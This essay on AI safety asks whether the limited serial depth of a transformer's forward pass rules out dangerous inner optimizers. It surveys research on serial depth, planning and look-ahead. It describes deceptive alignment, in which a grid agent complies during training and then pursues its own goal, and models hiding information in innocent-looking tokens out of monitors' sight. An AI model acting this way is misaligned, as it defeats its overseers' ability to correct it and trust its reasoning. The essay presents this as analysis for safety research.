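# Is shallow search enough to make a dangerous inner optimizer?

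## What is an inner optimizer, and why would a limit on depth matter?

An inner optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside the model. The concept comes from AI safety research. Engineers choose the training objective but don't specify the model's internal one, so researchers worry that the two could differ. If they did, the model might be very good at achieving something nobody asked for.

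One reply to this worry is that present-day language models can't take enough steps to do the sort of searching that would make them dangerous. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that produces each small piece of text by passing its input through the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is. On this view, a transformer can take only a few search steps per piece of text.

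### Base optimizer and inner optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this debate. Nobody programs the individual weights of a neural network. A programmer picks a score to improve and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction improves the score. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the weights. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its score the base objective.

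Suppose the network that training produces also runs an optimization algorithm, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. Then both the training process and the network are optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and call the criterion it uses to pick among its options the mesa-objective. In plainer words, these are the inner optimizer and the inner objective.

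"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies (rules for choosing actions), plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone are not enough. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who went through possible designs until one worked. Similarly, gradient descent tuned an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally does not search for anything itself.

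An observer could still infer a goal from what the bottle cap does. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred this way the behavioral objective. For a bottle cap, this is the true but useless objective "behave like a bottle cap".

In 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Evan Hubinger roughly why he focused on the inside of the system, when researchers can barely read the insides of neural networks and gradient descent mostly selects on behavior. Hubinger agreed that it does and said that this was the difficulty. A model that searches for ways to reach a goal and a model that follows learned rules can behave identically on every training example, then behave differently in a new situation. Estimating which of the two training will produce requires asking which is simpler or easier for gradient descent to find, and that depends on their internals.

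The term "inner optimizer" describes a whole network, because of the algorithm it implements, rather than a small agent inside it. Some inner optimizers are harmless. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a transformer that learns from the examples in its input by a computation equivalent to optimizing an inner objective function on them. A network that fits a curve in this way is not a threat. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about an objective and a search procedure that both carry over to the real world. The argument about depth applies to that kind of search, which ranges over actions and their consequences.

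### Red doors, and a model that waits

Their main illustration of a mismatch between objectives is an agent that learns to navigate mazes by trial and error with a reward. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, so an objective that rewarded reaching something red would have earned exactly the same score throughout training. Then someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might go to a blue door, fail to navigate because its skill did not carry over, or travel efficiently to the nearest red object. The last outcome is the worrying one, because the agent would still be competent but would be pursuing the wrong goal.

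Training cannot easily prevent this, because it scores what the model does and never touches the inner objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as a pair of nested maximizations, on the simplifying assumption that the inner optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

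The base optimizer chooses the network's weights, θ, by how well the resulting policy, π, does on the base objective. The policy comes from maximizing the inner objective. Any inner objective whose best policy also does well in training will pass, including one about red things. They offer evolution as an analogy but warn against relying on it heavily. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, and it produced human brains that care about food, company and much else, and that sometimes decide against having children.

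The other danger they describe is deceptive alignment. The model has a different objective from the one in training, but it represents enough about its situation to predict that training will change its weights if it scores poorly. If its objective concerns the long run, scoring well during training helps protect that objective.

Hubinger and colleagues work through a toy case on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, the agent's inner objective is to reach corner B, and the agent plays five episodes, of which only the first two are training. If the agent visits B during training, an update makes A its goal from then on. An agent that heads straight for B therefore reaches it only once, while an agent that goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards reaches B three times. Until the third episode, an observer could not distinguish this second agent from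 one that wanted A all along. The example assumes that the agent knows all these facts, so it shows why deception would help such an agent reach its goal, but not whether training would ever produce one. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative and say that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous inner optimizers.

In both stories, the agent seems to plan. The maze agent works out a route, and the grid agent compares two courses of action over five episodes and chooses the better one. The number of computing steps starts to matter when an agent plans like this.

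### What happens in one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. For a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token. The network computes this output through a series of layers, each of which transforms the lists of numbers that the previous layer produced. A layer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but it can't start until the previous layer has finished.

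Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many others run in parallel. Counting layers gives a rough estimate. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a measure from complexity theory that depends less on what one calls a layer. They treat the network's computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Adding four numbers, for example, has depth two, because two pairs can be summed at the same time and the results then added together. They also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table, listing the right output for every possible input, could compute any function at a depth of about the number of values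 in its input. The limit makes little difference for current transformers, whose inputs typically contain far more values than the network has steps of depth, but it could matter for much deeper designs.

A game of tic-tac-toe can illustrate the remaining terms. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the center, and it is O's turn.

```
X . .
. O .
. . X
```

Many players follow the rule that corners are worth more than edges. This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of a situation to a move or a score without comparing plans. O loses by following it in this position. If O takes a corner, X takes the last corner and threatens to complete two lines, and O can block only one.

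Explicit search would catch the mistake. It generates O's six possible moves, predicts X's replies to each, and compares the results by score. To follow every line of play as far as X's winning move, it has to look four moves ahead, through up to 360 sequences. A learned evaluation (also called a value function) is a trained estimate of how well things will go from a given position. A decent one would score the double threat as lost without searching further, so O would only need to look two moves ahead, at 30 positions. The search can score all 30 in parallel, but it can score O's own moves only after it has scored X's replies, and each further move of depth adds another sequential step.

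Look-ahead is the broader term, and covers any process in which the predicted consequences of future actions influence the present choice, whether or not the system lists the alternatives one by one. A policy network has no built-in search. It maps the board directly to a move, and a well-trained one would output an edge square. We can tell whether such a network has learned some form of look-ahead within its layers only by examining its internals. It hardly needs look-ahead for tic-tac-toe, since, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, simple rules are enough for perfect play.

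The policy network has done what *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls amortized optimization. An amortized optimizer does the heavy computation during training and stores the results as a mapping from situations to answers, so each answer afterwards takes only one forward pass. A direct optimizer works out a fresh answer to each new situation. The two work well together. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo have a direct search at their core, and use a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned evaluation to cut the search short.

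### The depth objection

The same post makes the case against inner optimizers in present networks. Direct optimizers typically need many iterations, so a network is poorly suited to implementing one if it has a forward pass of fixed length, no recurrence (no loop by which later results feed back into earlier stages) and no support for branching computations. The post presents this assessment as uncertain and allows that larger networks or new designs could change it.

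1. The danger requires inner optimization. A model that does not optimize for anything will neither pursue a wrong objective competently in new situations nor deceive its trainers.
2. Inner optimization is explicit search: generating candidate plans, predicting their results and comparing them by a score.
3. Useful search, meaning search good enough to be dangerous, needs many serial steps.
4. One forward pass has few serial steps.
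5. So one forward pass cannot contain the danger.

The claim that inner optimization is search comes almost directly from the 2019 definition. Complexity theory supports the claim that search needs many serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step algorithm solves efficiently. One of these problems is planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. They say this suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth, the number of serial steps in a pass, mostly follows the number of layers in openly available models and has grown slowly in recent years.

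Hubinger and colleagues expected that penalizing a model's running time would push training towards stored heuristics and away from inner optimizers. They also conjectured that the shallowest circuit solving a problem is never an inner optimizer, though they labeled this speculative.

### Where the replies part ways with it

Some people think useful search doesn't need many serial steps. The tic-tac-toe position is a small example, since a good evaluation halved the depth that O needed. With a perfect evaluation, a player would need to look only one move ahead, scoring the result of each possible move and choosing the best. On this view, the long computation happened during training.

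Others hold that pursuing a goal needs no search. Matthew Barnett's essay *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans, the standard example of inner optimizers, do not fit the 2019 definition, because most of the optimizing they do is implicit. Someone who accepts this can either widen the definition to include optimization without explicit search, or keep it and deny that the danger requires inner optimization, since a model made of heuristics might also competently pursue the wrong goal. In both cases the depth objection fails, because a limit on search would not rule out the danger.

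In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that their ultimate worry is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives to be expected. They call this assumption reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it is unnecessary, a network proven unable to search could still be unsafe, and if it is insufficient, finding a search process inside a network would not by itself show that the network is dangerous.

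Another objection to the claim that dangerous search needs many serial steps applies only to deceptive alignment. On this view, a forward pass may be too shallow for elaborate planning, but deception doesn't require any. The grid agent only needs to reason that it is in training, that a low score would lead to changes in it, and that it should therefore do the task for now. Multiplying two long numbers plausibly takes more consecutive steps than that.

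The last reply is that even if all four premises and the conclusion are true, the danger does not have to fit inside a single forward pass, as the argument implicitly assumes. A language model runs one forward pass per token and feeds each token back in as input to the next, so a long answer is a long serial computation. Models now routinely write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Conjecture distinguishes inner optimizers within a forward pass from ones that form across many passes, and mentions that a model could hide information for its later passes in innocent-looking tokens. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that a system able to save and recall intermediate results has more time to complete an optimization process.

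People can at least inspect the longer reasoning as long as the text between passes stays readable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure only the depth between one readable token and the next. That depth depends on the network's design. Sheffield and colleagues expect it to grow slowly if developers keep scaling up standard transformers, and to increase greatly if they switch to designs that carry internal states from one pass to the next without turning them into words.

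## How much search fits in one forward pass?

The depth objection is that a forward pass has few serial steps. Evaluating it requires defining a serial step and counting how many a forward pass has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do both with a circuit-based measure they call opaque serial depth.

### Counting the steps

Two sorts of operation count as one step each: combining two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller) and applying a function to a single number. For a network with weights θ and S parameters, the depth is

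$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here C ranges over the circuits that compute the same function as the network using at most polynomially many operations in S, and P ranges over the paths through C. The opaque serial depth is the longest stretch between consecutive points whose contents people can read. An ordinary language model produces a readable token after every forward pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass.

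Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends by applying a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies the ReLU (one step). The four units do this in parallel, so the layer has depth 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and applies the ReLU (one step). That makes 4.
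- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps), which makes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because each of the two long sums needs one more round of pairing. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13. Depth therefore grows much more slowly with width than with the number of layers.

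For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the same calculation gives at most 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, when each reads the longest text it supports. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its limit is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model and 20 to the larger. Sheffield and colleagues, who refined the measure for Redwood Research, found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000 steps, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

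Eleven thousand steps may sound like plenty of room for planning, but the steps are very small. Redwood Research's rule of thumb for a standard transformer is

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{text length} \rceil + 17\big)$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 layers and a width of 8,192, and processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so the whole pass has 8,600. The first two terms, 69 of the 86, come mostly from summing long lists of numbers pair by pair. One step of a plan, such as working out what a move leads to, plausibly takes at least a whole layer, so the number of planning steps that fit in one pass is closer to a hundred than to ten thousand.

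The Gemma figures are also only upper bounds. Any circuit that computes the network's function gives a bound, and finding the shallowest one is probably intractable, so the true depth may be lower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to calculate the bound automatically. It gave 5,728 for the smallest Gemma model, 28% more than the calculation by hand, because it laid out the same computation less efficiently. Even the true depth would measure only capacity, since the trained model may use most of its layers to recall facts or get the grammar right. A bound of 11,662 rules out computations that need a longer chain, but it isn't evidence that the model plans.

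### Why planning resists shallow circuits

The best theoretical support for the depth objection comes from Markov decision processes. At each step, an agent is in one of a set of states, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state according to known probabilities. Planning means finding the best action in every state.

The textbook method works backwards from the end. With one decision left, the agent only compares immediate rewards. With two left, the value of each action depends on the values from the previous calculation, and so on. Ten decisions take ten rounds, and each round must wait for the previous one to finish.

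There is good reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the rounds. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this kind of planning is as hard to parallelize as any problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. Every such problem can be translated into a planning problem, and the translation takes little depth. A shallow circuit of reasonable size for planning would therefore give a shallow circuit for every efficiently solvable problem. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, because some computations seem inherently sequential. This conjecture is called P ≠ NC. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NC is the class that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in far less time, a power of the logarithm of that size.

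A transformer with a fixed number of layers is a shallow circuit in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. If the conjecture holds, no such transformer can find the best plan in one forward pass for every Markov decision process, however large.

This result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases as the problems grow without limit. It does not establish the problem size at which a 100-layer network begins to fail, and finding a good enough plan in a typical situation may take far less depth than finding the best plan in the worst one. The result also depends on actions having random outcomes. If every action has one certain outcome, planning amounts to finding a route on a map, which many processors working in parallel can do quickly.

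### Trading width for depth

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes. The input lists the one-way links between a set of points, then gives a start and a goal. The model has to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. The trained models learned a faster method than following the links one at a time, which would take 16 steps for a goal 16 links away.

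A small example shows how it works. Two roads lead away from the start, S:

```
S → A → B → C → D
S → E → F → G → H
```

The goal is D, so the model has to choose between A and E. For each point, the model keeps a list of the points that lead to it, starting with only its immediate predecessor. In every round, the model finds the farthest entry on each point's list and adds that entry's list to the point's own.

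| | D's list | C's list | B's list | A's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | C | B | A | S |
| After one round | C, B | B, A | A, S | S |
| After two rounds | C, B, A, S | B, A, S | A, S | S |

After two rounds, D's list includes A but not E, so the answer is A. The lists cover one link at the start, two after the first round and four after the second. Three rounds would cover eight links, and ten would cover 1,024. The method requires a lot of parallel work. The second round uses B's first-round list to extend D's, but nothing in the first round shows that B's list will be needed, so every point's list has to be updated in every round. This suits a transformer because each layer processes all the tokens at once.

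Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer model on graphs of up to 41 points, with an even mix of short and long searches. It answered at least 96% of new problems correctly at every search length up to 20 links. Six layers can't cover 20 links at one link per layer. To find out how the model did it, they altered its inputs and its attention weights (which control how much the processing of one token draws on another) and traced the changes that affected the answer. Depending on search length, they could reconstruct an unbroken chain of list-merging from input to answer for 92% to 99% of test problems, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. Between 14% and 31% of the merges were inefficient, joining smaller lists than they could have.

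Useful search does not always need many serial steps. If each layer can double the number of links covered, a search can cover many links in a modest number of layers.

These problems, however, come with a complete map of at most 41 points. A chess player or company strategist has no list of every situation that could arise and has to generate the possible futures, whose number multiplies with each step. With ten options at every step, there are a million situations six steps ahead, and a network that merged them all in parallel would need room for all of them. Width can replace depth only if the possibilities fit inside the network, or if something prunes them until they do.

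### Optimization that is not planning

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) reported a different kind of optimization in a transformer's layers two years before the route-finding result. This was evidence that gradient descent can build an optimization loop into a fixed stack of layers, which some skeptics had doubted.

Their transformers learned to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, a fixed rule turns each observation into the next one, but the rule differs from sequence to sequence, so the network has to work it out from the items it has already received. One way to do so is to start with a guess, Φ, and adjust it to reduce the error on the sequence so far:

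$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The s terms are the observations. For each past pair, the formula compares the actual next observation with Φ's prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single layer of simplified attention, with suitable weights, performs exactly one step of gradient descent on this error. With more layers, a network can get closer to the best possible Φ. They then looked for the same mechanism in networks trained in the ordinary way. The first layer had learned to attach each observation to the one before it, as their theory required, and the networks' predictions were consistent with gradient-based learning spread over the later layers.

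They called the mechanism a mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable under the literal 2019 definition because it searches among possible values of Φ for one that does well on an objective. But it searches over descriptions of data that the network already has. The direction in which to adjust Φ is a sum over past pairs, which attention can compute in parallel. Planning searches over actions and their consequences in the world, where each prediction depends on the one before, and the sequence task involves no actions. The result counts against the claim that layers can't carry out optimization, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim about planning.

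### What training finds

A network that could represent a search algorithm won't necessarily learn one. When Saparov and colleagues trained their model on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two links away, it scored 93% on searches of four links and 26% on five. Training on an even mix of short and long problems enabled the model to search further.

Even with that mix, learning became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model at each graph size, each from different random starting weights. As they raised the maximum graph size towards 50 points, the share of copies that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger models did not help. At 31 points, the amount of training a network needed had no consistent relation to its size, across networks with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters. Letting the models write out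 intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, deliberately made the learning problem hard. Their graphs are like the one above, but with two to ten roads of equal length leading from S and the goal at the end of one of them. The model has to name the first point on the right road. All the roads look alike from the start, so no shortcut beats guessing. Each model trained on roads of only one length, and training scored only the final answer. A model that could trace half the route would score no better than one that guessed, so training could not reward partial progress.

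They counted a model as planning at a given depth if it beat chance clearly for at least one number of roads.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
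| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 |

The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so that model's figure is a lower bound.

Going from a toy network to GPT-4o added only two steps, but this gives the depth objection less support than it appears to, because the obstacle was training rather than the number of layers. Xu and colleagues gave the small transformer 16 and then 32 layers, and it still failed at a depth of four. Large models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The large models could therefore carry out longer plans than they could learn from training directly on problems of that length. Saparov and colleagues' small networks,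 which trained on easy problems as well as hard ones, reached 15 steps and more.

This makes *The Depth Ceiling* weaker support for the objection than its headline numbers suggest. Relying on it means assuming that training won't supply easier problems that build up to the hard ones, but ordinary training data is full of easy problems next to hard ones. Xu and colleagues accept that real tasks often contain local clues that could help training past the obstacle, but argue that failure on such a clean and simple task still tells us something about how poorly training finds hidden plans from final answers alone. That seems fair for tasks that offer no partial credit. The GPT-4o figure also comes from only 100 training examples per condition, because fine-tuning it was expensive, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more data would raise it.

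When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the route backwards from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. This large gap between written and unwritten planning is the main reason the researchers think monitoring a model's written reasoning can work.

### Designs that reuse their layers

So far we have assumed that each token goes through the stack of layers once. Other designs can do much more computation between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared how opaque serial depth grows in several of these designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and K the number of hidden reasoning steps.

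| Design | What happens out of sight | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One trip through the layers | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Internal results also pass from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Unreadable chain of thought | The last layer's output goes back in as input, K times | L × K(log T + log D) |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Internal results carry over from one query to another | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

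Lengthening a text from a thousand tokens to a million adds about ten steps to each layer of a standard transformer. In the recurrent design, it can add a million steps, each taking several operations. An unreadable chain of thought has an even larger effect. If the hypothetical 100-layer model took a thousand hidden reasoning steps before writing anything, its depth would rise from 8,600 to 8.6 million. The premise that few serial steps separate readable tokens is false for such models.

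Looped transformers are a milder case. They send each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next one. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a language model of this kind that lets users choose the number of loops at run time. Depth is the number of layers in the block times the number of loops, so a 60-layer block that runs twice is about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. The design also allows someone to run the block fifty times.

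OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), though OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's hidden serial depth is not much larger than that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka plays down the change, arguing that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have a similar effect.

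### Frontier models without written reasoning

Evaluators can test how much a model can do in one forward pass by telling it to answer immediately and checking that it used no reasoning tokens. They can summarize the results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, applies this to a suite of 37 benchmarks. The earlier GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes without written reasoning. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to measure its limit, and a direct fit gave 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper bound. The evaluators then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on which they assumed Astra would score zero. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8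 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros, and preferred to say only that the horizon was probably above 8 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using mathematics problems alone. The exact figure is uncertain, but there is strong evidence of a large jump from GPT-5.5. On a test that requires following chains of up to ten look-ups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%.

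Human working time is a poor measure of serial steps, because a model can recall in an instant what a person has to work out. Questions that chain several facts together are a better measure. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 such prompts and ran each at least 20 times. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra always got this right. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the last capital city down the Danube, to 62% when "Danube" was also replaced with the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when "Ulm" was then replaced with Einstein's birthplace. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30% on the easiest version and at most 4% on the others. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can link four or five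 facts without writing anything down, and Sol two or three. The test is informal, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so those are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a purer test of serial work, a list of small sums in which later lines use the results of earlier ones. Astra could handle about four times as much of this work as Sol, and about seven times as much as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to half.

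If Pachocki is right about the depth, these gains did not come from a much longer chain of steps. Subramani suggests that looping makes the same depth more useful. A fact stored in the network's early layers is out of reach once a token has moved past them, but a second pass through those layers makes it available again. Alternatively, the official count may leave something out. If the looped layers also pass hidden results from one token to the next, a long input could supply many more serial steps than a single token's pass through the stack. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the design. Either way, someone who had used GPT-4's depth to predict what Astra could do without writing out its reasoning would have guessed far too low.

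Extra width seems to help as well. The September evaluators added a meaningless string of counting numbers after each question. In a standard transformer, this gives the network more tokens to compute with in parallel but almost no extra depth. With 500 filler numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%.

Some of Astra's lowest scores came on puzzles that usually require a person to try an option, follow it to a contradiction and back out. It solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic constraints. It succeeded half the time on KenKen puzzles that would take a person roughly 15 seconds. It solved 78% of the chess puzzles, where a player who recognizes a pattern can often skip most of the search.

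## When is a short look-ahead enough?

In the tic-tac-toe position, a good learned evaluation halved the number of moves that O had to look ahead. If a few steps are usually enough in harder problems too, a forward pass with room for only a few planning steps could still choose well. One premise of the depth objection would then be false.

### Planning a few steps at a time

The standard version of this idea is H-step look-ahead, where H is the number of steps that an agent simulates before it relies on its evaluation. At every decision, the agent does the following:

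1. It simulates possible sequences of H actions.
2. For each sequence, it adds up the rewards along the way and the learned evaluation of the situation at the end.
3. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.
4. It observes what actually happens and starts again from there.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, write the total as

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V_H$$

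Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. The term V̂_H is the learned evaluation of the situation after H steps. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

The agent can pursue a goal far beyond its horizon if the evaluation reflects that goal. A driver could reach a town a hundred junctions away in a similar way if a sign on every road gave the remaining distance. At each junction, the driver would take the road with the lowest number. The driver would never need to plan more than one junction ahead, because the surveyors who measured the roads had already done the long calculation.

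A short look-ahead is enough only if the agent evaluates nearby positions accurately, and for distant goals very small differences matter. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.370 from 99 steps away and 0.362 from 101 steps away. An agent 100 steps away that looks one step ahead has to tell these values apart to choose the right direction. If its evaluation is 0.005 too low for the nearer position and 0.005 too high for the farther one, it moves away from the reward.

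Looking further ahead can make up for a poor evaluation, but the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) reduces the computation by processing each distinct situation only once, however many routes lead to it. This saves a lot of computation on a map, where routes often meet again, and much less where they keep branching.

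### How accurate the evaluation has to be

Suppose the evaluation is never wrong by more than ε in any situation. Suppose also that the agent has a perfect model of the world and always finds the sequence with the highest total. Sikchi and colleagues give a formula that then limits how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best possible behavior:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

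The factor of 2 appears because the evaluation may overrate the end of the chosen plan by ε and underrate the end of the best plan by the same amount. Both errors lie H steps in the future, so each is multiplied by γ^H. The denominator comes from summing the losses over successive blocks of H steps.

Sikchi and colleagues state this for an agent that replans after every step, but it holds only for an agent that carries out all H steps of a plan before making the next. An agent that keeps replanning can procrastinate. Suppose it looks two steps ahead and can either start a task or wait, and its value estimate is slightly too high for having just started and slightly too low for being further along. "Wait, then start" therefore scores higher than "start, then continue", so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison at every step, so it never starts. If it had carried out its first plan,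 it would have started on the second step.

A limit that does hold for replanning agents follows from the one-step case. Looking H − 1 steps ahead shrinks the error in the evaluation to at most γ^(H−1) ε. Choosing one step ahead with an evaluation of that accuracy loses at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the two limits are very different:

| Steps of look-ahead | Greatest loss if the agent completes each plan | Greatest loss if it replans after every step |
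|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198ε | 198ε |
| 5 | 38.8ε | 190ε |
| 10 | 18.9ε | 181ε |
| 50 | 3.1ε | 121ε |

For an agent that completes its plans, a few extra steps of look-ahead lower the limit on loss a lot. For one that replans, halving the evaluation error lowers the limit as much as 69 extra steps would. With a perfect evaluation, the loss is zero in both columns, even with one step of look-ahead.

These worst-case bounds are very loose. They assume that the evaluation errs in the most damaging direction at every decision. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step can earn a discounted total of at most 100. By the first row, it could still lose 99 of that 100 with an evaluation that is never wrong by more than half a point. In practice, many errors cancel out, and many choices are not close enough for an error to change them. A short look-ahead is provably enough if the evaluation is accurate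 enough, but only experiments can show how accurate evaluations are.

The table also assumes a perfect model, which favors deeper search. Each simulated step starts from the situation that the previous step predicted, so mistakes accumulate. If a model goes wrong 1% of the time at each step, the situation it predicts 20 steps ahead will be wrong about 18% of the time. An agent with a poor model and a good evaluation may do better by simulating fewer steps. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that look-ahead helps when the evaluation's errors outweigh the model's. An agent with an imperfect model also has good reason to replan often, despite the risk of procrastination, because it can then correct for what it failed to predict. Chess programs don't have this problem, since the rules determine exactly what each move leads to.

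### Taking search away from MuZero

MuZero, a system from Google's DeepMind, learns a policy, an evaluation and a model of its environment, and plans with all three. Its planning method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible futures one situation at a time. As in AlphaGo, the policy and the evaluation guide the search, and the program scores each situation by averaging the scores found below it in the tree.

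Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed parts of this search to find out what each contributed. MuZero can use deep search to work out better moves for its policy to imitate, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions in the final test. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks controlling a simulated body. The table gives median scores, on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full system 100%.

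| Where MuZero used deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for learning) | 46.7% |
| To work out moves to imitate | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and in the final test | 100% |

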